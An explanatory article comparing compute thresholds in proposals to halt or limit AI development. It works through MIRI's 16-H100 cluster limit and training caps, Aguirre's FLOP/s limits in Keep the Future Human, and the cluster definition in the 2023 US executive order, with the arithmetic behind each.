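# Chip-count and cluster-size thresholds in proposals to halt AI development or limit it to tools

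## How limits on chips and clusters are measured

Developers train today's most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. Since 2023 several groups have proposed limits on those chips to prevent superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task), or to confine AI to tools that people control. The proposed limits vary widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets a threshold at the computing power of 16 H100s, NVIDIA data-centre chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2023, revised 2025) instead sets speed limits, the higher of which is 10^20 operations per second. That is about 6,300 times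 MIRI's threshold, but because one limit is given in chips and the other in operations per second, comparing them takes a few definitions and some arithmetic.

### Totals and speeds

A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP is a count of these steps, such as the total used in a training run. FLOP/s is the number of steps a chip, or a group of chips, performs each second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the computation used in training to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed. The two measures are easy to confuse because chip makers often write FLOP/s as "FLOPS".

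A training cap limits the total FLOP that may go into a model. A cluster threshold applies to a set of chips that can share one job, and can be stated as a speed or as a number of chips. MIRI's 16 chips and Aguirre's 10^20 FLOP per second are both limits on speed, so comparing them takes only one conversion. Converting either into a training cap also requires knowing how long the chips will run.

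Totals also depend on which computation is counted. The Institute for Law & AI article reports that there is no agreed standard for measuring training computation. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and leave out test runs and later fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Act counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well, so the same model can have a higher total under the Act than in most estimates.

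### What counts as one H100

A chip's speed depends on the precision of its arithmetic, which is the number of bits used to store each number. Computers can use 32 bits, 16 bits or 8 bits, and using fewer makes the arithmetic faster but less exact. Labels such as FP16 and FP8 mean floating-point numbers of 16 and 8 bits. NVIDIA's product page for the H100 lists speeds from 34 trillion operations per second at 64 bits to 3,958 trillion at 8 bits, a more than hundredfold range.

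Some of those listed speeds also assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a suitable pattern. According to a footnote in an NVIDIA datasheet (2024), the starred speeds are half as high without sparsity. The H100's advertised 1,979 trillion operations per second at FP16 is one of these, so its speed for ordinary dense arithmetic is about 990 trillion.

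MIRI measures chips in H100-equivalents, defined by dense FP16 speed. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion FLOP/s in the current draft and 990 trillion in *Article II* of the web edition on the If Anyone Builds It site, a negligible difference. The unit is based on the SXM version of the H100. By NVIDIA's figures, the slower H100 NVL equals about 0.84 of an H100-equivalent, so even a count of H100s needs converting.

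Scher and colleagues also express the same unit as Total Processing Performance, which multiplies the dense speed by the number of bits in each number. For the H100 at FP16 that is 989 × 16, or 15,824. At FP8 the chip is twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the score hardly changes, and an owner cannot make a cluster look smaller by quoting a different precision. The unit leaves out a good deal, including how much memory a chip has and how quickly it can reach that memory. Scher and colleagues accept this because they consider such factors less important in training than operations per second, though they add a separate memory limit to their definition of a cluster.

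With the unit fixed, the conversion is one division. 10^20 FLOP/s divided by 989 trillion gives about 101,000 H100s.

### From chips to a training run

The link between hardware and training is a short formula:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

A chip's peak speed is the speed it would reach if it never waited for data from memory or results from other chips. Chips often do wait, and utilisation is the share of peak speed they achieve in practice. Scher and colleagues call 50 percent utilisation "realistic but optimistic".

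Suppose a company runs 1,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation for 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds. Each chip can perform up to 990 trillion FP16 operations per second, so the total is 1,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 × 2.59 million, or just over 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The European Commission (2025) already includes this method, which it calls a "hardware-based approach", in its guidelines on estimating training computation. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission also accepts estimates that use the model's architecture, rather than the chips, to calculate how many operations training needed.

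The formula can also be solved for the time a cluster needs to reach a given FLOP total. The table shows this time for 10^24 FLOP, above which MIRI's draft forbids training, and for 10^26 FLOP, a reporting threshold in the American order described below. As in the example, it assumes FP16 and 40 percent utilization.

| Cluster | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 H100s | 8 years | 800 years |
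| 100 H100s | 10 months | 80 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 29 days |

These figures are rough, because a developer can halve each of them by training at FP8 and utilisation tends to fall as clusters grow. Both effects are much smaller than the tenfold difference between one row and the next.

### Why a training cap needs a limit on hardware

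Even if the danger lies in large training runs, a cap on training alone is hard to enforce against an uncooperative developer. A cooperative developer can estimate the total computation before a run and document it afterwards, and the Institute for Law & AI article lists both among the advantages of training computation as a legal measure. An inspector facing an uncooperative developer has much less to go on, because the total builds up inside a building over weeks and nothing visible changes when it passes 10^24 operations.

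Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that hardware is the input to AI that governments can most easily control, because chips are physical objects that can't be copied freely like data and algorithms. Large clusters draw a lot of power, an authority can deny people access to those clusters, and a handful of firms dominate the key steps of chip production. This matters for a treaty because, as Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verification for International AI Governance*, the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on whether states can check each other's compliance.

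Inspectors can find hardware more easily when more of it is in one place. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect the search to be quite difficult. These estimates come from the people proposing the search and are not based on a trial.

Training compute is hard to observe, so a cluster threshold helps enforce the training cap through cluster speed, which is visible. Inspectors watch every cluster above a certain speed. A secret run above the cap is still possible in principle, but it has to use a slower cluster, which Scher and colleagues say makes it "infeasibly slow". In the table, a group with 1,000 unwatched H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in a month, whereas a group with ten would need eight years. By then, someone would probably have disclosed the run, or the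 chips would have worn out.

A developer could get around a cap on cluster size by splitting the hardware into many small clusters and joining them over a network. Definitions of a cluster therefore usually mention bandwidth, the rate at which data can pass between machines. Chips that train one model together must exchange results constantly, and a slow connection leaves them idle. In the formula, poor bandwidth lowers utilisation. Sastry and colleagues also discuss enforcing a cap by physically limiting the networking between chips, so that a large collection could never work efficiently as one machine.

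### What happens at the line

The numbers also differ because the plans have different goals. MIRI proposes a halt under which people could keep using current AI, but nobody would advance general capabilities until certain conditions were met, such as years of demonstrated success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend). *Keep the Future Human* is a tool-AI proposal whose subtitle includes the phrase "what we should build instead". Aguirre proposes that an international agency agree on computation limits with its member states, make those limits legally binding, and set standards for larger systems that stay below them.

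Different goals probably explain part of the gap between limits of 16 chips and 100,000. A halt fails if anyone can make real progress on unmonitored machines, so its designers want a limit low enough that any work below it is harmless. A proposal that aims for powerful tools has to allow the hardware needed to build and run them.

A low threshold is also less strict if crossing it has few consequences. Under a registration rule, the owner of a cluster or the developer planning a training run must notify an authority but may then proceed. Under a permission rule, they need the authority's consent first. A prohibition is a ban that no ordinary licence can lift. MIRI's training limits include both a permission rule and a prohibition. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and a run above 10^24 is illegal. MIRI's 16-chip threshold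 is milder, because owners of larger clusters may keep their chips if they house them in a declared facility and accept monitoring.

A threshold needs to be more accurate if crossing it triggers a ban rather than a report. A badly placed threshold creates some paperwork if it only triggers a report, but if it triggers a ban, it either outlaws harmless work or permits what the ban was meant to prevent. The Institute for Law & AI article recommends treating a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", since computation is an imprecise guide to how harmful a model will be. Scher and colleagues concede much of this. They would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use computation as the available proxy.

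### The American cluster definition of 2023

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, contains a cluster threshold that serves as a useful reference point. The Institute for Law & AI article calls the order the first living example of a compute threshold. Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to impose two reporting duties within 90 days, under the Defense Production Act. One applied to companies developing the most powerful models. The other applied to any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster", whether or not anyone was training a model on it. The owner had to report the acquisition, the cluster's existence and location, and its total computing power.

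The order required the Secretary to define the technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date, and it set interim conditions until then. A cluster was covered if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by networking of over 100 Gbit/s, and had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. The reporting threshold for models was 10^26 operations in total, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data.

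As the table shows, a cluster of about 100,000 H100s, the size that meets the 10^20 FLOP/s threshold, reaches 10^26 FLOP in about a month. The government would have heard about both the run and the machines capable of it.

The order's wording left gaps, however. All three conditions had to hold at once, so two data centres on opposite sides of a road, each with 60 percent of the threshold speed, fell outside the definition even if their owner linked them. The order also did not specify a numerical precision. The threshold equals about 101,000 H100s at dense FP16, about 51,000 at dense FP8, which NVIDIA also advertises for training, and about 25,000 at FP8 with sparsity, which is arguably the "theoretical maximum". It therefore varies by a factor of four depending on which figure a reader takes from the specification sheet. MIRI's unit avoids this ambiguity by fixing the precision and excluding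 sparsity.

These provisions required only registration. The order did not require anyone to get permission before building a cluster, and it did not ban any training run because of its size. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), along with dozens of his predecessor's other orders.

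## MIRI's draft agreement: sixteen H100-equivalents

MIRI proposes a halt that could last for decades. To achieve it, Scher and colleagues would limit the computation used in training, restrict research into better training methods, and monitor nearly all AI chips. The 16-chip limit determines which chips are monitored, and owners of smaller groups of chips can keep them where they like.

The limit has to be low enough that work below it is harmless, but high enough that ordinary people never exceed it by accident and governments have some chance of finding the clusters above it. Sixteen H100-equivalents is a compromise between these requirements.

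### What counts as a covered chip cluster

Article II of MIRI's draft defines a covered chip cluster as any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with a total computing capacity greater than 16 H100-equivalents. That is 15,840 trillion operations per second, at 990 trillion per H100-equivalent.

The article also states the limit as a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 253,440, which is 16 times an H100's score of 15,840. The score counts each multiply-accumulate, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, as two operations. (The combined speed of 16 H100s is also 15,840, but only because TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the operation, which here is 16.) A cluster's capacity is the sum of its chips' scores, so slow cables or poor utilisation do not lower it.

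Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three tests:

- they are physically in the same place;
- the machines that hold them can exchange data at more than 25 Gbit/s in total;
- someone has networked them to perform workloads together.

The American order's definition covered only clusters that met all of its conditions, whereas MIRI's covers chips that meet any one of three tests. The two data centres on opposite sides of a road, which fell outside the order, would count as one cluster under MIRI's definition if a fast cable joined them or if they shared a job over a slow one. Chips stacked in a warehouse count even if nobody has plugged them in, and Article V treats broken chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction.

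Scher and colleagues picked 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so a person at home should never reach it. It is a quarter of the speed in the American order.

The wording is looser in other places. Read literally, "any set of AI chips" includes 17 H100s a company keeps in 17 different cities, which would make the three tests pointless. Article V suggests a narrower meaning, because it allows small stocks of chips to stay where they are if nobody combines them, networks them into a covered cluster or moves them between sites to avoid monitoring. The draft also leaves a cluster of exactly 16 H100-equivalents neither covered nor exempt, because Article II covers clusters *greater than* 16 and Article V describes exempt ones as having *less than* 16.

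That matters because H100s usually come in servers of eight, and two such servers are the obvious purchase for anyone who wants to stay within the limit. The table applies Article II to them and to some larger or newer machines. According to NVIDIA's specifications, each B200 (a chip from Blackwell, the generation after the H100) in a standard eight-chip server performs about 2,250 trillion dense FP16 operations per second. The Blackwell chips in a GB200 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 of them, reach about 2,500 trillion each. NVIDIA's headline figures are twice as high because they assume sparsity.

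| Hardware | Dense FP16 speed (trillion FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | Covered under Article II? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two eight-chip H100 servers | 15,840 | 16 | No, exactly at the limit |
| Three eight-chip H100 servers | 23,760 | 24 | Yes |
| One eight-chip B200 server | 18,000 | 18 | Yes |
| One GB200 NVL72 rack | 180,000 | 182 | Yes |

Scher and colleagues list the GB200 rack and the three H100 servers (if they are in the same building) as examples of covered clusters. They also list a Huawei system with 384 chips, a group of 32 Google TPU v6e chips, and every supercomputer.

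The B200 server is over the limit, even though it holds half as many chips as the two H100 servers. Seven B200s would come to 15.9 H100-equivalents, just under the limit. The shorthand "sixteen chips" is therefore a poor guide to how many chips someone may keep, unless the chips are H100s.

The definition also depends very little on what a chip was made for. Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they rely on total capacity. The agreement requires monitoring of any hardware that exceeds the limit and could be configured to train or run AI, including a supercomputer that forecasts the weather.

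### The training limits behind the number

One reason for the threshold of 16 is that it helps enforce the draft's training limits. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval for runs starting at 10^22 FLOP, and sets a limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Governments can't recall them, but a limit on further training can keep people from improving them very much.

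The draft requires developers to count FLOP both as raw operations in the format they used and as the FP16 equivalent, and the higher figure applies. Developers therefore can't lower their count by training at FP8, which uses shorter numbers.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains how the team chose its figures, starting from the fact that nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could automate AI research. Scaling laws relate the computation used in pre-training to a model's error when it predicts text, but they don't determine where the limit should go. A given prediction error doesn't correspond to a fixed level of capability, and the laws hold only while algorithms and the quality of training data stay the same, which at present they do not. MIRI compares the situation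 to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and concludes that the right response is to brake.

The draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP per training run is below what developers have already used. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models close to the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI did not consider the frontier models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense, so the limit includes a margin of safety.

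The team expected to need that margin. It imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years later, when better methods would have made a 10^24 model more capable. It also thought frontier models might be getting close to dangerous abilities. As evidence, MIRI cited AI companies that could no longer rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

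MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous systems. It hopes these are some way beyond the current frontier but can't tell how far, so it recommends staying below the frontier as a precaution. Keeping every new model weaker than the existing ones is not itself MIRI's aim, though some people might want that, for instance because they worry that even small improvements will put people out of work.

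The limit is set at 10^22 partly because a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed it by accident and models of that size have so far appeared harmless. Monitoring runs above 10^22 would also let officials see what developers can achieve with a given amount of computation. If secret research had made training more efficient, officials might notice the improvement in those runs and could lower the limits.

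MIRI openly calls this a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to produce superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement begins, and that 10^22 is too little even with methods that people develop illegally afterwards. The bet on 10^22 relies on inspectors, who would allow only techniques from an approved list in any run above that level. But inspectors can check only the runs they know about, so much depends on how much someone can do on hardware they never see.

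### From training limits to sixteen chips

Scher and colleagues answer that question for 16 H100s at FP8, where each chip performs about 1,980 trillion dense operations per second. At 50 percent utilisation:

16 × 1,980 trillion × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

Dividing 10^22 by this speed gives about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, or about two years.

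These assumptions favour the violator. At FP16 and 40 percent utilisation, the same 16 chips would need 18 days to reach 10^22 and five years to reach 10^24. A treaty can reasonably assume a competent violator, and FP8 is the right precision to use because the draft counts FP8 operations in full.

On the same assumptions, a single H100 would need 32 years to reach 10^24, so a cluster of N chips would need 32/N years. The formula gives no reason to choose 16 chips over another number. Eight chips would take four years, 32 would take one, and 100 would take about four months. Scher and colleagues settle on the two years that 16 chips would take, which they consider "somewhat impractical" for a violator. MIRI says a run that long would be unprecedented and that someone might detect it.

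In today's market nobody would spend two years on one training run, because competitors would overtake the model long before it was finished. A halt removes that pressure. If the frontier stays where it is for decades, a patient group loses much less by waiting. But its model would still have been trained with less computation than models that anyone could download in 2025, and would be ahead of them only if the group also had better methods. The two-year delay is therefore a reasonable safeguard if the research restrictions work, but a weak one otherwise. Scher and colleagues make a similar judgement when they call the 16-chip limit "plausibly sufficient" in combination with those restrictions.

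The chip limit does much less to enforce the two lower training limits. Scher and colleagues accept that someone with undeclared chips could reach 10^22 FLOP in a week. But if 16 H100s ran for a year, they could perform 5 × 10^23 FLOP, fifty times the level at which inspectors are supposed to approve a run and check its methods. So for unmonitored hardware, the assumption that illegal new methods won't produce superintelligence has to be true at 5 × 10^23 FLOP or more.

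The hardware limit also wouldn't stop someone from exceeding the limit on further training of older models. Sixteen H100s reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, which is a practical length for a training run. Such a run would still be illegal, and a whistleblower might report it.

This also affects the claim that small training runs are safe enough to leave alone. Scher and colleagues think that whatever people can train on 16 H100s in a realistic time "probably poses minimal risk". The good record of models trained with 10^22 FLOP only partly supports this, because 16 H100s can do far more computation than that in a realistic time. Larger models are better evidence, since developers had released systems trained with several times 10^24 FLOP by 2025, and MIRI judged that even the frontier was not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. That supports leaving clusters of 16 unmonitored as long as training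 methods stay roughly the same.

### Hobbyists, university labs and the search for small clusters

Scher and colleagues argue that very few individuals own $500,000 worth of AI chips and that a few old games consoles would not put anyone over the limit. They give no ownership figures, but the claim is easy to believe at that price.

It is less clear whether organisations would fall below the threshold. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so sixteen H100s are equivalent to roughly 50 to 160 ordinary PCs. No household has that many, but a large gaming café or an animation studio might have them in one building, which is enough to make them a cluster. Whether their graphics chips count as "AI chips" is unclear. Article II includes graphics processors and other hardware that people can effectively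 repurpose for AI, but leaves the precise definition to an annex that nobody has written yet.

Even if the limit had little effect on hobbyists, it would affect some universities as well as the big AI companies. The same MIRI summary describes 16 H100-equivalents as about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university lab, so some academic clusters would be below the limit and others above it. A department that buys one eight-chip B200 server would exceed it. Scher and colleagues don't consider this a heavy burden, since owners of small clusters could move their chips to a monitored data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

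The low limit also requires governments to look for small clusters, which are much harder to find than large ones. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts for the chips alone. A site like that has electrical substations and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts and could sit in an ordinary office building.

Scher and colleagues rate each search method by the size of cluster it can find. They consider satellite and aerial surveillance very useful at 10,000 chips and above, somewhat useful at 1,000, and of no use at 100 or fewer. To find clusters of 16, a government would depend mainly on:

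- mandatory reports from owners;
- payments to people who hand in their chips;
- sting operations;
- monitoring of the black market.

Foreign inspectors have a harder task because they need to know whether the government itself is hiding chips. The team therefore puts more weight on sales records and whistleblowers for foreign inspections. But sales records miss many chips. The team estimates that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

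These ratings are also untested, and MIRI concedes that governments probably can't reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s. It says it gave ease of monitoring little weight when it chose the training limits. Scher and colleagues add that they stopped at 16 partly because lower limits become increasingly infeasible. The difficulty of searching therefore helps explain why the limit isn't lower, but people who propose a higher limit can also cite it as an argument against 16.

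### Getting to sixteen in stages

Article V gives governments 120 days to find all their covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities. In their notes, Scher and colleagues suggest a phased alternative, in which governments could declare every data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones in later stages. This would give intelligence services time to improve their methods before they had to look for small clusters. Scher and colleagues compare this approach to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. However, phasing would also give states more time to hide chips and set up secret data centres.

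The report's appendix on locating chips sets a faster schedule for the largest clusters than the notes do. Authorities would start on the first day by monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips. The table compares this schedule with the time each size of cluster would need to reach the training limits, again at FP8 and 50 percent utilisation.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for monitoring larger clusters |
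|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | None |

At 10,000 chips and below, the deadlines closely follow the times in the third column, but only for clusters at the bottom of each size range. A cluster of 1,000 H100s that began training on the first day would need 12 days to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP, and authorities are supposed to be monitoring everything larger by Day 10. A cluster of 9,000 H100s could also go unmonitored until Day 10, but would reach the limit in little more than a day. A cluster of 90 could go unfound for two years and would need about four months.

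How much this matters depends on how many chips are in the smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues estimated this by fitting a Pareto distribution (in which a few very large items make up most of the total) to data on AI supercomputers. On their estimate, the early stages would bring most of the world's AI chips under monitoring, but most clusters are small and would be covered much later. Although the unmonitored chips would be a small share of the total, the report argues elsewhere that the danger comes from their absolute number, not their share.

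The two-year target seems to conflict with the 120 days in Article V. The most natural reading is that 120 days is the legal deadline and two years is a forecast of how long enforcement would take. The appendix supports this reading. Under its timeline, owners should have reported all covered clusters by Day 100, and the remaining time is for finding clusters of 16 to 100 chips. If the forecast is right, the smallest covered clusters would go unmonitored for about as long as a 16-chip cluster needs to reach 10^24 FLOP.

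### Eight, sixteen or sixty-four

MIRI's figure was originally lower. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would lead to human extinction. An early version of the agreement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the book's website. It already sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents, but a footnote describes this as twice the limit the book mentions as clearly safe, so the book's figure was eight.

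The footnote gives no calculation to support doubling the threshold from eight chips to 16. It calls 16 "likely still safe for some time yet" and leaves later changes to the agency that would run the treaty. By the 32/N formula, the doubling cuts the time needed to reach 10^24 FLOP from four years to two. The higher threshold also lets an owner keep a second H100 server without monitoring.

The limit has stayed at 16 since then. The full report of November 2025 kept both the number and the definition but changed much else, including who would run the agreement. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* extended the definition to clusters with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s. The May summary repeats the 16-chip limit without mentioning memory. Scher and colleagues' shorter version of the report, which came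 out in July 2026 for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, also keeps 16, along with the training limits of 10^22 and 10^24.

Scher and colleagues say the limit may have to come down despite the problems of enforcement, and give eight H100-equivalents as an example. At that limit, an owner could keep one H100 server or three B200s outside monitoring. Under their draft, the head of the coalition's technical body could lower the limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

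One reader of MIRI's online announcement argued that a limit of 16 is too strict and that about 64 H100s would be safe. The largest training runs at the time took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the reader calculated that 16 H100s at 50 percent utilisation would need 1,981 years to match them. Since those runs had caused no catastrophe, the reader saw no need for such a wide margin and proposed a limit at which a cluster would need about 50 years to match the frontier. The reader assumed that better algorithms would cut the compute needed tenfold, to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which about 64 chips could perform in 50 years.

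A member of MIRI's team replied that most of the disagreement came from the choice of target. The reader wanted to keep unmonitored clusters from reaching 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while MIRI's target is 10^24, 500 times lower. The team member also recommended calculating with FP8, since developers had begun to train at that precision. That change alone reduces the reader's figure from 64 chips to 32.

The tenfold allowance for algorithms is the weakest part of the reader's calculation. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and at that rate a tenfold improvement takes about two years. A tenfold allowance for half a century makes sense only if the research restrictions work almost perfectly. Another reader pointed out, in favour of a higher limit, that a frontier-scale model wouldn't fit in the memory of 16 H100s.

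The reply is right that the choice of target matters most. If MIRI kept its training limit and raised the chip limit to 64, an unmonitored cluster could reach 10^24 FLOP in six months, and the training limit would offer much less protection. If it applied the reader's 50-year standard to 10^24 FLOP, nobody could keep even one H100 unmonitored. The case for 64 chips is therefore a case for a higher training limit. For a violator with 64 chips to need two years to reach the training limit, MIRI would have to raise it to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about what it took to train DeepSeek-R1.

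## Keep the Future Human: 10^18 and 10^20 operations per second

Anthony Aguirre, a physics professor affiliated with the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies), would let AI development continue within limits meant to prevent superintelligence and full artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines full AGI as AI that can do essentially all human intellectual work at or above the level of top experts.

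*Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre's plan of March 2025, limits total computation as well as speed. The higher speed limit, 10^20 FLOP/s, restricts how fast an AI system may run, so a company could legally own hardware capable of more than that in total.

### Three rules that use a speed

*Keep the Future Human* proposes two of its rules in chapter 8, "How to not build AGI". The first would require developers to report the computation they use to train and run any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. They would start with good-faith estimates every quarter, and eventually each output would carry a cryptographic record of its totals. Under the second, governments would impose hard caps of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind an output and 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed of inference (running a trained model to produce outputs).

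Keep the Future Human's hardware rule, set out in its *Appendixes*, applies to chips in a cluster that has a fast internal network and can perform 10^18 FLOP/s. Such a cluster needs stronger verification, including regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The threshold refers to the speed the cluster could reach, whatever its owner uses it for.

| Rule | What the speed describes | Speed | Matching total |
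|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | An AI model in operation | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP |
| Stronger verification | A fast-networked cluster | 10^18 FLOP/s | None |
| Hard cap | An AI model in operation | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^27 FLOP |

Reporting and verification have the same threshold, 10^18 FLOP/s, but one can apply without the other. Suppose a company has 2,000 H100s on one fast network, with a combined speed of about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and uses them to run 100 unconnected copies of a small model. The cluster needs the governor's permission because it could exceed 10^18 FLOP/s. Each copy runs at only about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so its speed alone would not oblige the company to report the model.

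### Where the figures come from

In a footnote to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre equates the reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s "very roughly" with 1,000 H100s or 100 B200s. He puts the price of the B200s at about $5 million and says either cluster would reach 10^25 FLOP in several months.

The H100 figure is right for dense FP16, which Aguirre recommends elsewhere in the essay as the standard precision. But at that precision, reaching 10^18 FLOP/s takes about 440 B200s, not the hundred given in the footnote. A hundred would be enough only at a lower precision, perhaps with sparsity as well. The rule would therefore allow a company over four times as many B200s as the footnote suggests, unless regulators chose a different precision.

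Dividing each total by the matching speed gives a more exact version of "several months":

10^25 FLOP ÷ 10^18 FLOP/s = 10^7 seconds

10^27 FLOP ÷ 10^20 FLOP/s = 10^7 seconds

At peak speed, the time would be ten million seconds, or about 116 days. At 40 percent utilisation, it would be about nine and a half months. These times come from arithmetic, and Aguirre does not comment on the match between the two pairs.

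A company with competitors would rarely want to wait that long. To reach 10^25 FLOP in 30 days at 40 percent utilisation, it would need nearly 10,000 H100s, about ten times the size at which stronger verification begins. Most training runs large enough to report would therefore use hardware that the governor already monitored.

The 10^20 cap applies to a model's outputs, so it does not limit the size of a training cluster. A developer could train on a million H100s, whose combined speed is almost 10^21 FLOP/s, without breaking any cap until total training compute reached 10^27 FLOP. At 40 percent utilisation, that would take about a month.

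Aguirre says he set the cap at 10^27 FLOP because no one had yet trained an AI system with that much computation. He calls total computation a "very imperfect" proxy for capability and risk, but says inspectors can measure it. He would adjust the cap as researchers learned more about how capability grows with computation. He estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, one-fiftieth of the cap.

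Another of Aguirre's footnotes recommends a precautionary approach to deciding where to stop. He argues that once a company has built a system at great expense, it will face enormous pressure to use it, and someone may leak or steal it. He therefore considers it dangerous to develop systems first and judge their safety afterwards. His cap conflicts with this to some extent, because it is above every existing model and so lets developers build some new systems before judging their safety. MIRI applied similar reasoning and set its training limit below the frontier.

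### How the limits rose

The paper first appeared in 2023, and its earlier versions had much lower limits. A 2024 version set the training limit at 10^25 FLOP (10 yottaFLOP) and required stronger verification for fast-networked clusters capable of 10^16 FLOP/s (10 petaFLOP/s). A footnote described the same speed as a "computation limit", so it seems to have been both the threshold for verification and the cap on operation.

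| Limit | 2024 version | March 2025 version | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 100 times |
| Verification of clusters | 10^16 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s | 100 times |
| Speed of operation | 10^16 FLOP/s (apparently) | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10,000 times |

The old verification threshold equals about ten H100s, fewer than the 16 that MIRI later chose. By March 2025, the old training limit of 10^25 FLOP had become the level at which developers must report.

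In both versions of the proposal, a cluster at the verification threshold would need 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to reach the training limit at full speed, so a developer hiding just below the threshold could not realistically break the limit. MIRI's proposal offers weaker protection against this, since 16 H100s could reach its limit of 10^24 FLOP in about two years. But MIRI's training limit is a thousand times lower, so it would prevent much smaller systems.

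Aguirre does not explain the increases where he sets out the new caps. The training cap likely rose because the industry had already passed the old limit. He estimates that GPT-4 used twice the compute it allowed, and in *Keep the Future Human* he puts other leading models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Keeping the old limit would have barred companies from training new versions of products they already sold.

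The speed cap rose much more, and Aguirre's estimates of the computation needed to match human speed may explain why. The original GPT-4 needed about 560 trillion operations for each token (a word or piece of a word), and he estimates that a system must produce about seven tokens a second to keep up with human thought, which works out to about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Aguirre puts the figure at 3 × 10^15 and gives a general range of 10^15 to 10^16. The old limit was at the top of that range.

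Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 use far more computation, because they work through many intermediate steps before they answer. Aguirre estimates that o3 spent between 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP on each question in ARC-AGI, a test of abstract problem-solving. A competent person needs perhaps 10 to 100 seconds per question, so he estimates that matching a human's speed takes around 10^20 FLOP/s, the same figure as the new cap.

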